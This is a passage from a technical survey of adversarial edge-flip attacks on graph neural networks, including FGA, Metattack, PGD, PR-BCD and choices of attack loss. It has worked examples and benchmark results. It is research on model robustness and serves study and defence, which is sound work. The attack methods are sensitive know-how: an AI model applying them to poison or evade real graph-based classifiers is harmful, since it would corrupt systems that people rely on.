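K corresponds to the budget Δ. The loss uses the target's true label, which a user trying to hide knows but an outsider might have to guess. Chen and colleagues retrained the GCN on the altered graph before counting its mistakes, as in the Nettack experiments.

Like Nettack, FGA has a direct variant, which suits a user who controls only their own links, and an indirect one, which is harder to notice. It also has an unlimited variant that can flip the link between any two nodes. This variant needs a gradient for all n² entries of A, which takes a lot of memory when the graph is large.

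*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, June 2018) had already described nearly the same rule as FGA's, under the name GradArgmax. *MGA* (2020) later added momentum to FGA, carrying part of the earlier gradients over into each new round.

### The fast gradient sign method

FGA is easy to confuse with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for images. FGSM changes the whole input x in one step:

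x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J)

J is the model's loss, and ε is small enough that people don't notice the change. Every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly, so the slope at the original image is a good guide to the effect of a small step. In one of their tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

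Each entry in an unweighted graph's adjacency matrix is 0 or 1, so an attack cannot make small changes such as adding 0.01 to every entry. FGA instead uses the gradient to choose one edge to flip at a time, and recalculates the gradient after each flip.

Zügner and colleagues used FGSM as their gradient attack baseline. They describe it only as a direct attack on the target, adjusted so that the result stayed binary, and don't say whether they recalculated the gradient between flips. Their FGSM results therefore may not hold for FGA.

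### Slopes on the eight-node graph

The eight-node example shows what goes wrong when the slope is used to estimate the effect of a full flip. The example uses the same linear model as before, so this estimate is the only difference from Nettack. With two classes the loss equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so ranking the allowed flips by the gradient of the loss gives the same order as ranking them by the slope of the margin.

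Adding the edge 0–3 can be treated as raising its value smoothly from 0 to 1, with the degrees of nodes 0 and 3 rising with it. The slope is the rate at which the margin changes at the start. For a deletion, the value falls from 1 to 0.

| Flip | Change in margin predicted by the slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0–6 | −0.878 | −0.445 |
| Add 0–3 | −0.778 | −0.448 |
| Remove 0–1 | −0.056 | −0.076 |

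FGA picks 0–6, while the exact scores slightly favour 0–3. The slope also predicts nearly twice the true effect of each addition.

Degree normalisation causes this. When the flip begins, the new edge to node 6 gains weight at a rate of 1/√(3 × 2) = 0.408. By the end, the degrees have risen to 4 and 3, and the edge has a weight of 0.289. The margin curve therefore flattens as the edge value increases. At an edge value of 0.5, the margin is 0.697 for 0–6 and 0.711 for 0–3, so 0–6 still lowers it more. The two curves cross before the edge value reaches 1.

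The gradient overestimates the effect of adding a link to node 6 because the node has few links. One more link raises its degree by half, from 2 to 3, but raises node 3's degree by only a third.

One wrong choice costs just 0.003 here, but the errors add up. This is FGA's full run with Δ = 4, beside Nettack's:

| Step | FGA's flip | Fall predicted by the slope | Margin after FGA's flip | Margin after Nettack's flip |
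|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 0–6 | 0.878 | 0.555 | 0.552 |
| 2 | Add 0–7 | 0.522 | 0.307 | 0.265 |
| 3 | Add 0–3 | 0.379 | 0.089 | 0.022 |
| 4 | Add 0–4 | 0.285 | −0.070 | −0.388 |

Both attacks change the label on the fourth flip, but FGA only just succeeds because it never deletes an edge. At step 3, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.171 for deleting edge 0–1 and 0.379 for adding edge 0–3. The true falls are 0.237 and 0.218, so the deletion was the better flip. The gradient overestimates the effect of adding an edge because the new edge raises node degrees, which reduces its own weight. It underestimates the effect of deleting an edge because the deletion strengthens the edges that remain.

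### Gradient errors in real networks

A full GCN adds another source of error, the ReLU. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, point out that ReLU(x) rises by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its gradient computed at x = 0 is 0. An attacker who uses only the gradient at x = 0 would miss this change.

Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual change in loss for several entries of the adjacency matrix. The two often differed a lot, and in two of the plots they had opposite signs, so choosing by gradient would have meant making a flip that helped the target. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) checked how common this is by sampling edges around each node of Cora-ML, and found several cases for every node. They also found pairs of edges that moved the loss one way when flipped separately and the other way when flipped together.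 FGA's recalculation accounts for flips already made, but like Nettack it doesn't look ahead to later ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) includes a formal proposition that flips chosen by gradient are not guaranteed to improve the attacker's objective.

The gradient also depends on the surrogate's random starting weights. In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) retrained a surrogate 500 times from different starting weights and recorded the gradients of two edges. The better edge to attack averaged about 0.007 and the worse one about 0.004, but the gradients varied enough that a single training run could reverse the order.

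Averaging the slope over the whole flip removes the error caused by curvature, because for one edge the average slope between 0 and 1 is exactly the true change. A few evenly spaced points approximate this average well. Wu and colleagues applied this method, called integrated gradients, to a related attack that follows the gradients of the class scores instead of the loss. On 100 random targets, this lowered the share still classified correctly from 4% to 0% on Cora, from 6% to 1% on Citeseer and from 4% to 1% on PolBlogs.

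Liu and colleagues used plain gradients to shortlist 64 candidates per round, then averaged the gradient at five points for only those candidates. In their global poisoning attack, leaving out the shortlist and the averaging raised the GCN's accuracy by 0.9 to 1.3 points, depending on the dataset. The averaging therefore helps, but attacking with the plain gradient alone still causes most of the drop in accuracy.

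Deletions give the clearest measure of how much a gradient attack loses, because there are few enough of them to try every one. Dai and colleagues allowed the attacker to delete a single edge within two hops of the target:

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | After the gradient's choice | After the best possible deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.60% | 63.00% | 62.50% |
| Cora | 81.00% | 71.30% | 70.70% |
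| PubMed | 79.90% | 72.40% | 71.80% |
| Finance | 88.67% | 86.33% | 85.22% |

On the three citation networks, the gradient came within 0.6 points of the best result. On Finance, a transaction network of 2.4 million nodes, it did about two thirds of the possible damage. This test doesn't measure how well the gradient chooses additions, for which the example's slopes were much less accurate. Yet Wu and colleagues found that all the attacks they tried, including Nettack, tended to add edges rather than remove them.

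### FGA against Nettack and DICE

Chen and colleagues tested FGA on PolBlogs, Cora and Citeseer, with 20 random targets from each class and at most 20 flips per target. They report the attack success rate, or misclassification rate, and the average number of modified links needed to succeed. A target still classified correctly after 20 flips counted as 20 in that average.

Besides Nettack and random flips, they compared FGA with DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), which Waniek and colleagues devised to hide communities from detection software. This version deletes some of the target's links at random and then joins the target to random nodes of other classes, so it uses the labels but no model. The table gives the success rate on the GCN, followed by the average number of links.

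| Attack | PolBlogs | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA, unlimited | 87.9%, 8.4 | 100%, 2.5 | 100%, 3.5 |
| FGA, direct | 85.7%, 8.8 | 100%, 3.2 | 100%, 3.9 |
| FGA, indirect | 25.5%, 17.6 | 88.3%, 6.8 | 91.4%, 7.7 |
| Nettack | 83.0%, 11.9 | 92.9%, 6.1 | 87.5%, 6.9 |
| DICE | 50.3%, 11.9 | 55.0%, 9.1 | 70.4%, 9.9 |
| Random | 0%, 20.0 | 6.3%, 17.0 | 2.5%, 19.4 |

Direct FGA beat Nettack on all three networks and needed about half as many links on Cora. It was also faster, although both methods' running times grew linearly with the number of flips. Unlimited FGA did only slightly better than direct FGA, so most of the useful flips evidently involve the target.

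Chen and colleagues then fed the same altered graphs to five methods that learn a description of each node from the network: GraRep, DeepWalk, node2vec, LINE and GraphGAN. Direct FGA transferred well, with success rates of at least 96% on Cora and 80% on PolBlogs, but its lead over Nettack shrank. For GraRep on Cora, FGA needed 5.57 links and Nettack needed 5.94. On PolBlogs, Nettack needed fewer links than FGA for DeepWalk and LINE. Part of FGA's large lead on the GCN may therefore come from using a GCN as its surrogate, while Nettack used a linear one.

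Well-connected nodes were much harder to attack. When Chen and colleagues targeted the 40 highest-degree nodes of PolBlogs with 20 edge flips per target, direct FGA fooled the GCN on 45% of them and Nettack on 10%. Because the budget was fixed, these results are more informative about high-degree nodes than the Nettack paper's breakdown by degree.

Zügner and colleagues, by contrast, had found gradients less effective than Nettack. On the GCN, their FGSM baseline trailed Nettack by two points on Cora-ML and by 35 on PolBlogs. Wu and colleagues, who used the same scheme of 40 targets per dataset, found no real difference between the two attacks on the citation networks. FGSM and Nettack each left one target in 40 correctly classified on both Cora-ML and Citeseer, with almost identical average margins.

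The real disagreement is therefore about PolBlogs, where the two tests were quite different. For an average PolBlogs node, Zügner and colleagues would have allowed about 29 flips, while Chen and colleagues allowed 20. FGSM also may not have recalculated the gradient after each flip, as FGA does. Nettack also has to pass a test on the degree distribution, which FGA does not. That constraint may explain why Nettack succeeded on an average of only 13% of targets, compared with 67% for DICE, in another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, on a social network of 62 dolphins. A few flips would visibly change the degrees in so small a network.

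FGA's results are also hard to check. Ngo and colleagues, who later ran both attacks under one protocol, note that the evaluation code was never released. They also found it unclear whether the averages cover different random splits of the data, or whether Chen and colleagues tuned each victim model. In the test on Cora's 40 highest-degree nodes, direct FGA scored 87.18% and Nettack 85.71%, but no whole number of successes out of 40 gives either figure. The percentages match 34 out of 39 and 30 out of 35, which suggests that the two attacks were not always tested on the same nodes.

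## Attacks on all nodes at once, 2019 to 2021, with relaxed edges and a suitable loss

Nettack and FGA each aim at one node. In a global attack, the attacker must also decide which nodes are worth the flips.

In the eight-node graph, Nettack's four flips changed node 0's label and left the other seven nodes correctly labelled. An attacker who considers the whole graph can change two labels with three flips. Deleting the edge 6–7 and adding 6–0 and 7–1 gives nodes 6 and 7 a margin of −0.081 each, so the linear model mislabels both. These nodes are easy targets because each has only one link to lose. You can't tell this from the clean margins, which are 1.0 for all eight nodes.

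A single flip also affects several nodes. Adding the edge 0–3 lowers the margins of nodes 0 and 3 to 0.552, and those of their neighbours 1, 2, 4 and 5 to 0.804. A global attacker wants the flips that together push the most nodes' margins below zero.

A gradient method cannot directly minimise the number of correctly labelled nodes. This number stays constant while a node's margin shrinks and drops by one when the margin crosses zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth loss summed over all nodes. Until 2021 this was usually cross-entropy, which FGA also uses to attack a single target.

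### Metattack and gradients through training

Zügner and Günnemann (2019) tried a simple extension of Nettack that picks unlabelled nodes at random and attacks them one after another. With every node in the network allowed as an attacker, it did not finish within three days on Cora-ML or PolBlogs. The same paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, presents their own method, Metattack.

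Metattack is a poisoning attack, so it has to estimate how a flip would change a model trained on the altered graph. Every weight update in training uses the adjacency matrix A, so Metattack trains the linear surrogate Â²XW for 100 steps and then differentiates the attacker's loss backwards through all of them. This meta-gradient estimates how the loss after training would change with each entry of A. The attack flips the node pair whose meta-gradient predicts the greatest gain for the attacker, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats until the budget runs out. The attacker does not know the test nodes' labels, so the strongest version, Meta-Self, uses the surrogate's predictions instead.

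With a budget of 5% of the edges, Meta-Self raised the error of a GCN retrained on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%. A version that saves compute by ignoring how the weights depend on the graph raised it to only 17.2%. Citeseer was the only network on which the repeated Nettack attack finished. There, Nettack raised the error from 28.5% to 31.9%, and Meta-Self raised it to 34.6%.

Metattack does most of its damage through the weights the model learns in training. In a separate test, Zügner and Günnemann used it to change 25% of Cora-ML's edges. A model trained on the clean graph was still 83% accurate on the altered graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. A model trained on the altered graph was only 52% accurate, even on the clean graph. This suggests that Metattack's flips would do little as an evasion attack.

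### Projected gradient descent over relaxed flips

Metattack and FGA commit to one flip at a time and rarely undo it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adjusted all the possible flips together instead. They gave each of the n(n − 1)/2 node pairs a value s(i, j) between 0 and 1, where 0 means no flip and 1 means a full flip. This is a relaxation of the original problem, in which only 0 and 1 are allowed. The altered graph becomes

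A′(i, j) = A(i, j) + s(i, j) if the edge is absent, and A(i, j) − s(i, j) if it is present.

A GCN can process fractional edges without any change, since a node's degree is then the sum of its edge weights. With the model's weights fixed, the attacker solves

maximise Σ over nodes v of L_v(A′), with every s between 0 and 1 and Σ s ≤ Δ.

The method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from minimising the negative of this loss, which is the same as climbing the loss itself. It runs as follows:

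1. Give every pair a starting value of s.
2. Compute the gradient of the total loss with respect to every s.
3. Move each s in the direction that raises the loss, by a step size η times its gradient.
4. Project the values back onto the allowed set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds.
6. Convert the fractional values into whole flips by random sampling.

Xu and colleagues used T = 200 and a step size of 200/√t in round t, so the steps shrank as the search went on.

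Step 3 can push values above 1 or below 0, and it can push their sum above the budget Δ. Projection replaces them with the closest allowed values, measured by the sum of squared differences. If clipping each value to the range from 0 to 1 brings the sum within Δ, the attack keeps the clipped values. Otherwise it subtracts the same amount μ from every value and then clips, choosing μ so that the sum is exactly Δ.

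Take three possible flips with values (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) after a gradient step, and a budget of 1. The sum is 2.0, so the values have to come down by 1 in total. Subtracting a third from each nearly works, but it makes the last value negative, and after clipping the sum is 1.033. The right amount is μ = 0.35:

| Flip | Before projection | After subtracting 0.35 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
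| 2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.0 | | 1.0 |

Every value that ends strictly between 0 and 1 must have moved by the same amount. If flip 1's value had dropped more than flip 2's, raising the first slightly and lowering the second by the same amount would keep the sum the same and bring the result closer to the starting point.

The attack finds μ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains μ. Here the interval runs from −0.7, the smallest value minus 1, to 0.9, the largest value. The midpoints are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.35, and the fifth is exactly μ. The number of halvings depends on the interval's width and the required precision, but each one has to add up all the values.

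Once the budget is full, projection subtracts μ from every value in every round, so a flip keeps its value only if its gradient is large enough to offset this. A flip that looked good early can therefore fall to zero when better ones appear, which cannot happen in a greedy attack.

### Turning fractions back into edges

The search ends with fractional values of s, but each edge in a real graph is either present or absent. Xu and colleagues therefore treat each s as the probability of making the corresponding flip. They draw 20 random sets of flips, discard any that exceed the budget, and keep the one that does the most damage.

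For (0.55, 0.45, 0), a draw contains flip 1 alone with probability 0.30, flip 2 alone with probability 0.20, neither with probability 0.25 and both with probability 0.25. Drawing both exceeds the budget of 1. It is very unlikely that all 20 draws would exceed the budget here, but it is possible in general. Geisler and colleagues prevented this by replacing the first draw with the Δ flips that have the largest values, which here means flip 1.

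The relaxed graph can make an attack look stronger than it is. In the eight-node example, giving the edge 0–3 a value of 0.5 lowers node 0's margin to 0.711. Adding the whole edge with probability 0.5 would give a margin of either 0.552 or 1.0, which averages 0.776. The half-edge lowers the margin more because the margin curve flattens, as in FGA's example. This error disappears when every s ends at 0 or 1, but the search doesn't guarantee that. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the error.

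PGD also needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, so later attacks optimise only a sampled block of pairs at a time.

### How PGD compared with greedy attacks

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on Cora and Citeseer with 1,000 test nodes and a budget of 5% of the edges. They used two losses, cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which comes from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack on image classifiers. The CW loss lowers a node's margin only until the node is misclassified. The greedy attack in the table is Metattack without retraining. All the figures are misclassification rates over the test nodes, with the GCN's weights fixed.

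| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD, CW loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

On Cora, PGD made the network mislabel about 98 more test nodes than it did on the clean graph, using at most 271 edge flips. The greedy attack made it mislabel 70 more. Meta-Self was less effective than the greedy attack, as expected for a method that works mainly by corrupting training.

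For models that are retrained, Xu and colleagues alternated 20 training steps, which updated the model's weights to reduce the damage, with one PGD step, which changed the flips to increase it. This min-max attack reached 30.8% on Cora, against 29.6% for Meta-Self. On Citeseer, Meta-Self reached 39.7%, against 39.6% for the better version of the min-max attack. Xu and colleagues warn that the retrained weights may be poor, which would exaggerate the damage.

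Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PGD on Metattack's meta-gradients. They found that this attack, Meta-PGD, was often stronger than the original, greedy Metattack. Starting from a graph already altered by a different attack sometimes helped, which suggests that the search can get stuck.

On a model with fixed weights, the min-max attack was weaker than ordinary PGD, with a misclassification rate of 26.4% against 28.0% on Cora when both used cross-entropy. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) used the min-max attack, along with DICE and random flips, to test a defence against non-targeted evasion attacks, though ordinary PGD would probably have been a harder test.

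### Where cross-entropy sends the budget

In these experiments, the choice between cross-entropy and the CW loss barely mattered. Geisler and colleagues showed in 2021 that both work poorly for a global attack, especially when the budget is small compared with the number of nodes.

They had noticed that the cross-entropy loss could rise throughout an attack while accuracy barely fell. In some runs on a single-layer GCN, with a budget of 1% of the edges, accuracy dropped during the first rounds and then recovered almost to its clean level, although the loss kept rising. They plotted the margins of the attacked nodes on PubMed and found that, with cross-entropy, much of the budget went to nodes that the model had already misclassified on the clean graph. Attacking these nodes raises the loss but doesn't lower accuracy.

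By the chain rule, a node's contribution to an edge's gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the node's margin, multiplied by the slope of the margin with respect to the edge. The loss therefore determines each node's weight. With two classes and a margin m between their logits, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the size of its slope is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. A node that the model confidently misclassifies has p near 0 and a weight near 1, while a node that it barely classifies correctly has a weight of about one half.

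Liu, Luo and colleagues reached the same conclusion about poisoning attacks in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023). They measured the slope with respect to the probability instead of the margin, which gives a weight of 1/p. A node with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 10, four times that of a node with probability 0.4. Each flip lowers the probability further and raises the weight again, so the attacker keeps returning to nodes that are already misclassified.

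The CW loss avoids this by ignoring misclassified nodes, but it gives every correctly classified node the same slope, so an attacker has no reason to prefer a node that one edge flip would misclassify over a node that needs ten. In the worst case, according to Geisler and colleagues, the attack uses its whole budget to lower the margins of confident nodes without changing any predicted label.

### Two properties and a proposition

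Geisler and colleagues set out two properties that a loss for global attacks should have:

- Property I: for a misclassified node, the slope with respect to the right class's logit is zero, so there is no gain from attacking the node further.
- Property II: among correctly classified nodes, the loss rises faster for a node closer to the decision boundary, where the margin is zero.

Cross-entropy lacks property I, and the CW loss lacks property II.

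Proposition 1 in their paper explains why both matter. Suppose an attacker takes the nodes in the order given by the slope of the loss, steepest first, and spends what is needed to change each label until the budget runs out. If the loss has both properties, this attacker mislabels the largest possible number of nodes, provided that two assumptions hold:

- Assumption 1: the attacked nodes are independent, meaning that the parts of the graph that determine their predictions don't overlap.
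- Assumption 2: the number of flips needed to change a node's label depends only on the size of its margin, and grows with it.

The proof is an exchange argument. With these properties, the attacker targets nodes in order of increasing margin, and therefore in order of the perturbation they require. Suppose another plan skipped one of these nodes and attacked one that requires more perturbation. Attacking the skipped node instead would mislabel just as many nodes with no more perturbation, so targeting nodes in order of increasing margin is at least as good as any other plan.

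Neither assumption holds exactly. Adding an edge in an undirected graph affects the nodes at both ends, so the attacked nodes are never fully independent, though overlaps matter less when the graph is large and the budget is small. The eight-node graph breaks Assumption 2. Nodes 0 and 6 both have a margin of 1.0, but mislabeling node 0 takes three direct flips, while mislabeling node 6 takes two (deleting 6–7 and adding 6–0).

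Geisler and colleagues also proved a version in which the number of flips only has to grow with the margin on average. For a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML, they report that each of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins took exactly one flip to mislabel. A small global attack would mostly target nodes like these, so the assumption is reasonable for the nodes that matter most. Real attacks choose edges rather than attacking nodes one after another, so the proposition is a good argument for a type of loss but doesn't guarantee how well any real attack will do.

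### Masked cross-entropy and the tanh margin

The simplest fix is masked cross-entropy (MCE), which averages cross-entropy over only the nodes the model still classifies correctly. With two classes, MCE has both properties.

Geisler and colleagues also proposed the tanh margin:

L = −tanh(m)

Here m is again the margin between logits. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is steepest at zero and almost flat at both ends. This loss doesn't strictly have property I, because a node that has just become misclassified still contributes to the gradient. It satisfies two looser conditions, which require the loss to level off for confidently misclassified nodes and to be steepest near the boundary on either side.

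The table gives the size of the slope with respect to the margin, calculated for two classes. For MCE, it leaves out the averaging over nodes.

| Margin (logits) | Probability of right class | Cross-entropy | CW | MCE | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

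A node with a margin of −3 is already misclassified, yet cross-entropy gives it more than twice the weight of a node at 0.5, which one or two edge flips might cause to be misclassified. The tanh margin loss gives nodes near zero about 80 times the weight of nodes at either extreme.

Liu and colleagues proposed a closely related fix for poisoning. Their attack, GraD, lowers the average probability of the right class. With two classes, that probability equals (1 + tanh(m/2))/2, so GraD's loss has the same shape as the tanh margin but is twice as wide. On Cora, with a budget of 5% of the edges, a GCN retrained after GraD was 71.4% accurate, against 75.8% after Meta-Self and 81.7% on the clean graph. GraD also beat Meta-Self with every other combination of dataset and model except GraphSAGE, another graph neural network, on PolBlogs, where accuracy was 66.0% after GraD and 64.1% after Meta-Self.

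### Why masked losses make PGD oscillate

MCE has both properties, but Geisler and colleagues found that it hardly improved on cross-entropy when they used it with PGD. They traced the problem to the projection step.

In the earlier example, three flips have values (0.55, 0.45, 0) and the budget is 1. If each flip is aimed at a different node, and flip 1's node becomes misclassified once flip 1's value passes 0.5, that node now has a gradient of zero under MCE or the CW loss. If the next gradient step adds 0.2 to each of the other two flips, the values become (0.55, 0.65, 0.2), which add up to 1.4. Projection subtracts 0.133 from each, leaving (0.417, 0.517, 0.067). Flip 1 is now below 0.5, so its node is correctly classified again. Its gradient returns, its value climbs, and the cycle can repeat. In one of the researchers' runs with the CW loss, accuracy fluctuated around 0.7 from about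 the 25th round on.

Under the tanh margin, a node just past the boundary keeps a large gradient. If flip 1 also gains 0.2, the values before projection are (0.75, 0.65, 0.2). Projection subtracts 0.2 from each and returns them to (0.55, 0.45, 0), so the node stays misclassified. The gradient becomes small only when the node is far enough past the boundary to stay misclassified if the flip loses some of its value.

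A greedy attack doesn't have this problem. It flips whole edges, and no later correction shrinks those flips, so it can stop targeting a node as soon as the node's predicted label changes.

### Comparing the losses on Cora-ML

Geisler and colleagues compared the losses on several networks, with the model's weights fixed. Their greedy attack makes one flip at a time, choosing the one with the largest gradient, as FGA does, but it sums the loss over many nodes. On Cora-ML, the GCN's accuracy was 0.827 before any attack, and the budget was 10% of the edges, or about 800 flips. Lower accuracy after the flips means a stronger attack.

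| Loss | Accuracy after greedy attack | Accuracy after PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.736 | 0.720 |
| CW | 0.709 | 0.751 |
| MCE | 0.641 | 0.736 |
| Tanh margin | 0.653 | 0.662 |

Replacing cross-entropy with MCE roughly doubled the greedy attack's damage, from 9.1 points to 18.6. PGD did slightly worse with MCE than with cross-entropy, as expected from the oscillation, but the tanh margin raised its damage from 10.7 points to 16.5.

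The table also complicates the earlier result that PGD beats greedy search. PGD is ahead when both attacks use cross-entropy, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues, but the greedy attack is ahead by about two points when each uses its best loss. Part of PGD's apparent advantage in 2019 may therefore have come from the use of cross-entropy, which weakened the greedy attack more. The table covers only an undefended GCN, and Geisler and colleagues found that PGD-style attacks did better than greedy ones when attacking a defended model directly.

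The advantage of the tanh margin is largest at small budgets. For PGD on the same GCN, the accuracy figures were:

| Budget (share of edges) | Cross-entropy | Tanh margin | Damage with tanh relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.815 | 0.797 | 2.5 times |
| 5% | 0.767 | 0.726 | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 0.720 | 0.662 | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 0.618 | 0.537 | 1.4 times |

The gap in accuracy keeps growing, but the relative advantage shrinks. With more flips to spend, wasting some on lost nodes matters less.

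The order of the losses changes in other settings. On ogbn-arxiv, the elu margin loss was slightly stronger than the tanh margin at budgets above 7.5%. Like the CW loss, it gives every correctly classified node the same slope, but the slope fades gradually after the label changes instead of dropping to zero. Geisler and colleagues suggest that an attacker with plenty of flips does better to start with the confident nodes, which are the hardest to misclassify. They also point out that the ogbn-arxiv budget allowed about four times as many flips per attacked node as on the smaller networks, because they attacked only the test nodes, 29% of the total, but set the budget as a share of all edges.

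Cross-entropy also worked better against some defended models. When the researchers applied edge flips chosen on an ordinary GCN to their own defence, Soft Median GDC, PGD lowered accuracy to 0.745 with cross-entropy and 0.758 with the tanh margin, again with a budget of 10% of the edges. Since these were transfer attacks, the result may reflect which flips carry over to a different model more than which loss is best for attacking the defence itself.

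Later work mostly supports the analysis. Mujkanovic and colleagues used the tanh margin, or the margin between probabilities, as the default loss in their attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the losses without gradients. Their attack, EvA, is a genetic search that starts with many candidate sets of flips, discards the weaker ones and combines the best into new candidates. Because it needs no gradients, it can use accuracy itself as the score. When they replaced accuracy with cross-entropy, the search used the budget poorly, while a margin-based loss tracked accuracy well. But EvA was much stronger than PR-BCD, which already uses the tanh margin, so the loss cannot be the only weakness of gradient attacks. Other possible weaknesses are the gap between fractional and whole edges and errors in the gradient itself.

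## Projected randomized block coordinate descent, 2021, searching a sampled part of the graph

PGD keeps a value for every pair of nodes, 14.3 billion of them on ogbn-arxiv, and nearly all of those values end at zero because the attacker can make only Δ flips. Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which Geisler and colleagues introduced together with the tanh margin loss, runs the same search on a random sample of b pairs, called the block, and keeps renewing the sample.

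The name comes from randomized block coordinate descent, which adjusts only a random subset of the variables at each step. Yurii Nesterov analysed this method for very large optimisation problems. After each step, PR-BCD keeps the pairs in its subset that have gained weight and replaces the rest, which Geisler and colleagues compare to survival of the fittest.

### The algorithm, step by step

The attacker needs a trained model, the graph, a loss, a budget Δ and a block size b.

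1. Draw b pairs of nodes at random from the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs.
2. Give every pair in the block a flip weight of zero.
3. Run the attacked model on the graph with the weights applied as fractional edges.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss for each of the b weights, and add the step size times the gradient to each weight.
5. Project the weights onto the budget, as in PGD.
6. Drop the weakest pairs from the block and draw new ones, again with a weight of zero.
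7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for a set number of epochs (rounds). Then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune, repeating steps 3 to 5 on the final block with a shrinking step size.
8. Sample sets of whole flips from the weights, as in PGD, and keep the set that does the most damage.

By step 6, the projection has usually pushed many weights to zero, and the attack replaces all the pairs with zero weight. If more than half of the weights are still above zero, it drops the smallest ones too, so at least half of the block is new in every epoch. For their global attacks, Geisler and colleagues used 500 epochs, with the last 100 for fine-tuning.

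The search can get worse from one epoch to the next, so the attack also returns to its best epoch at the end of each stage. The implementation in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph neural networks, evaluates each epoch by making the Δ flips with the largest weights and running the model again on the resulting graph. It saves the block and its weights if the result is the best so far.

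The library keeps every weight above zero, starting each at 0.0000001, because some operations on sparse tables silently delete entries of zero. The nonzero weight also makes deletions identifiable: when a candidate pair is already an edge, adding its flip weight to the edge's own weight of 1 gives a total above 1, such as 1.26. The code subtracts that total from 2, leaving an edge weight of 0.74.

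### One epoch on the eight-node graph

Node 0 is the target, and the block contains the seven pairs that include it. The loss is the negative of node 0's margin, and the step size and the budget are both 1. All the weights start at zero, so the first gradient is the slopes from FGA's example with their signs reversed. After the gradient step, the seven values add up to about 4.2, and the projection subtracts 0.618 from each to bring the total down to 1.

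| Flip | Weight after the gradient step | After subtracting 0.618 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0–6 or 0–7 | 0.878 | 0.260 | 0.26 |
| Add 0–3, 0–4 or 0–5 | 0.778 | 0.160 | 0.16 |
| Remove 0–1 or 0–2 | 0.056 | −0.562 | 0 |

The two deletions have zero weight, so the attack drops them from the block. Five of the seven weights are still positive, which is more than half, so PyTorch Geometric's code would also drop one of the three additions tied at 0.16. A dropped pair can come back in a later draw, which matters for this graph because deletions are the best flips once node 0 has two class-B neighbours.

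The five partial edges together lower node 0's margin to 0.421, while no single whole flip gets it below 0.552. PGD's half-edges produced the same error, known as the relaxation gap. More epochs don't close it here. If the block stays the same, a second step moves the weights to 0.25 for nodes 6 and 7 and 0.17 for nodes 3, 4 and 5, and the margin barely changes. A search that keeps lowering the fractional margin will never end at a single whole edge, because every whole edge gives a higher margin than the mixture.

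The second step begins to correct the ranking, though. On the altered graph, the slope for 0–3 (0.407) is larger than the slope for 0–6 (0.384), whereas on the clean graph it was smaller.

The final sampling can finish the correction. Suppose the attack stops after the first epoch and tries 20 sets of flips. The first set takes the flip with the largest weight, 0–6 or 0–7, and gives a real margin of 0.555. The other 19 are random draws. About a third of such draws contain no flip, and about a quarter contain two or more and so exceed the budget. Another 19% consist of exactly one of the flips 0–3, 0–4 and 0–5, each of which gives a margin of 0.552. The chance that at least one of the 19 draws is such a set is 98%. The attack runs the model on each altered graph, so it will keep that flip for its lower margin, which is also Nettack's choice.

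The gain is tiny on this graph, and sampling helps less when the budget is large, because 20 draws cover very few of the possible sets of 800 flips. Random draws also go over budget about half the time, since the number of flips drawn equals Δ only on average.

The step size affects how much of this correction is possible. With a step size of 10, the first projection would leave 0.5 on each of 0–6 and 0–7 and nothing on the other five flips. The fractional margin would be 0.476, much closer to the 0.555 that either flip actually achieves, but the sampling could no longer find 0–3. In an example script for the library, packaged in Debian as *rbcd_attack.py*, the developers recommend a step size large enough to use up the budget within a few epochs, partly because large steps reduce the effect of the relaxation gap. The eight-node graph suggests that such large steps also have a drawback, at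 least in the first epoch.

### Memory and the block

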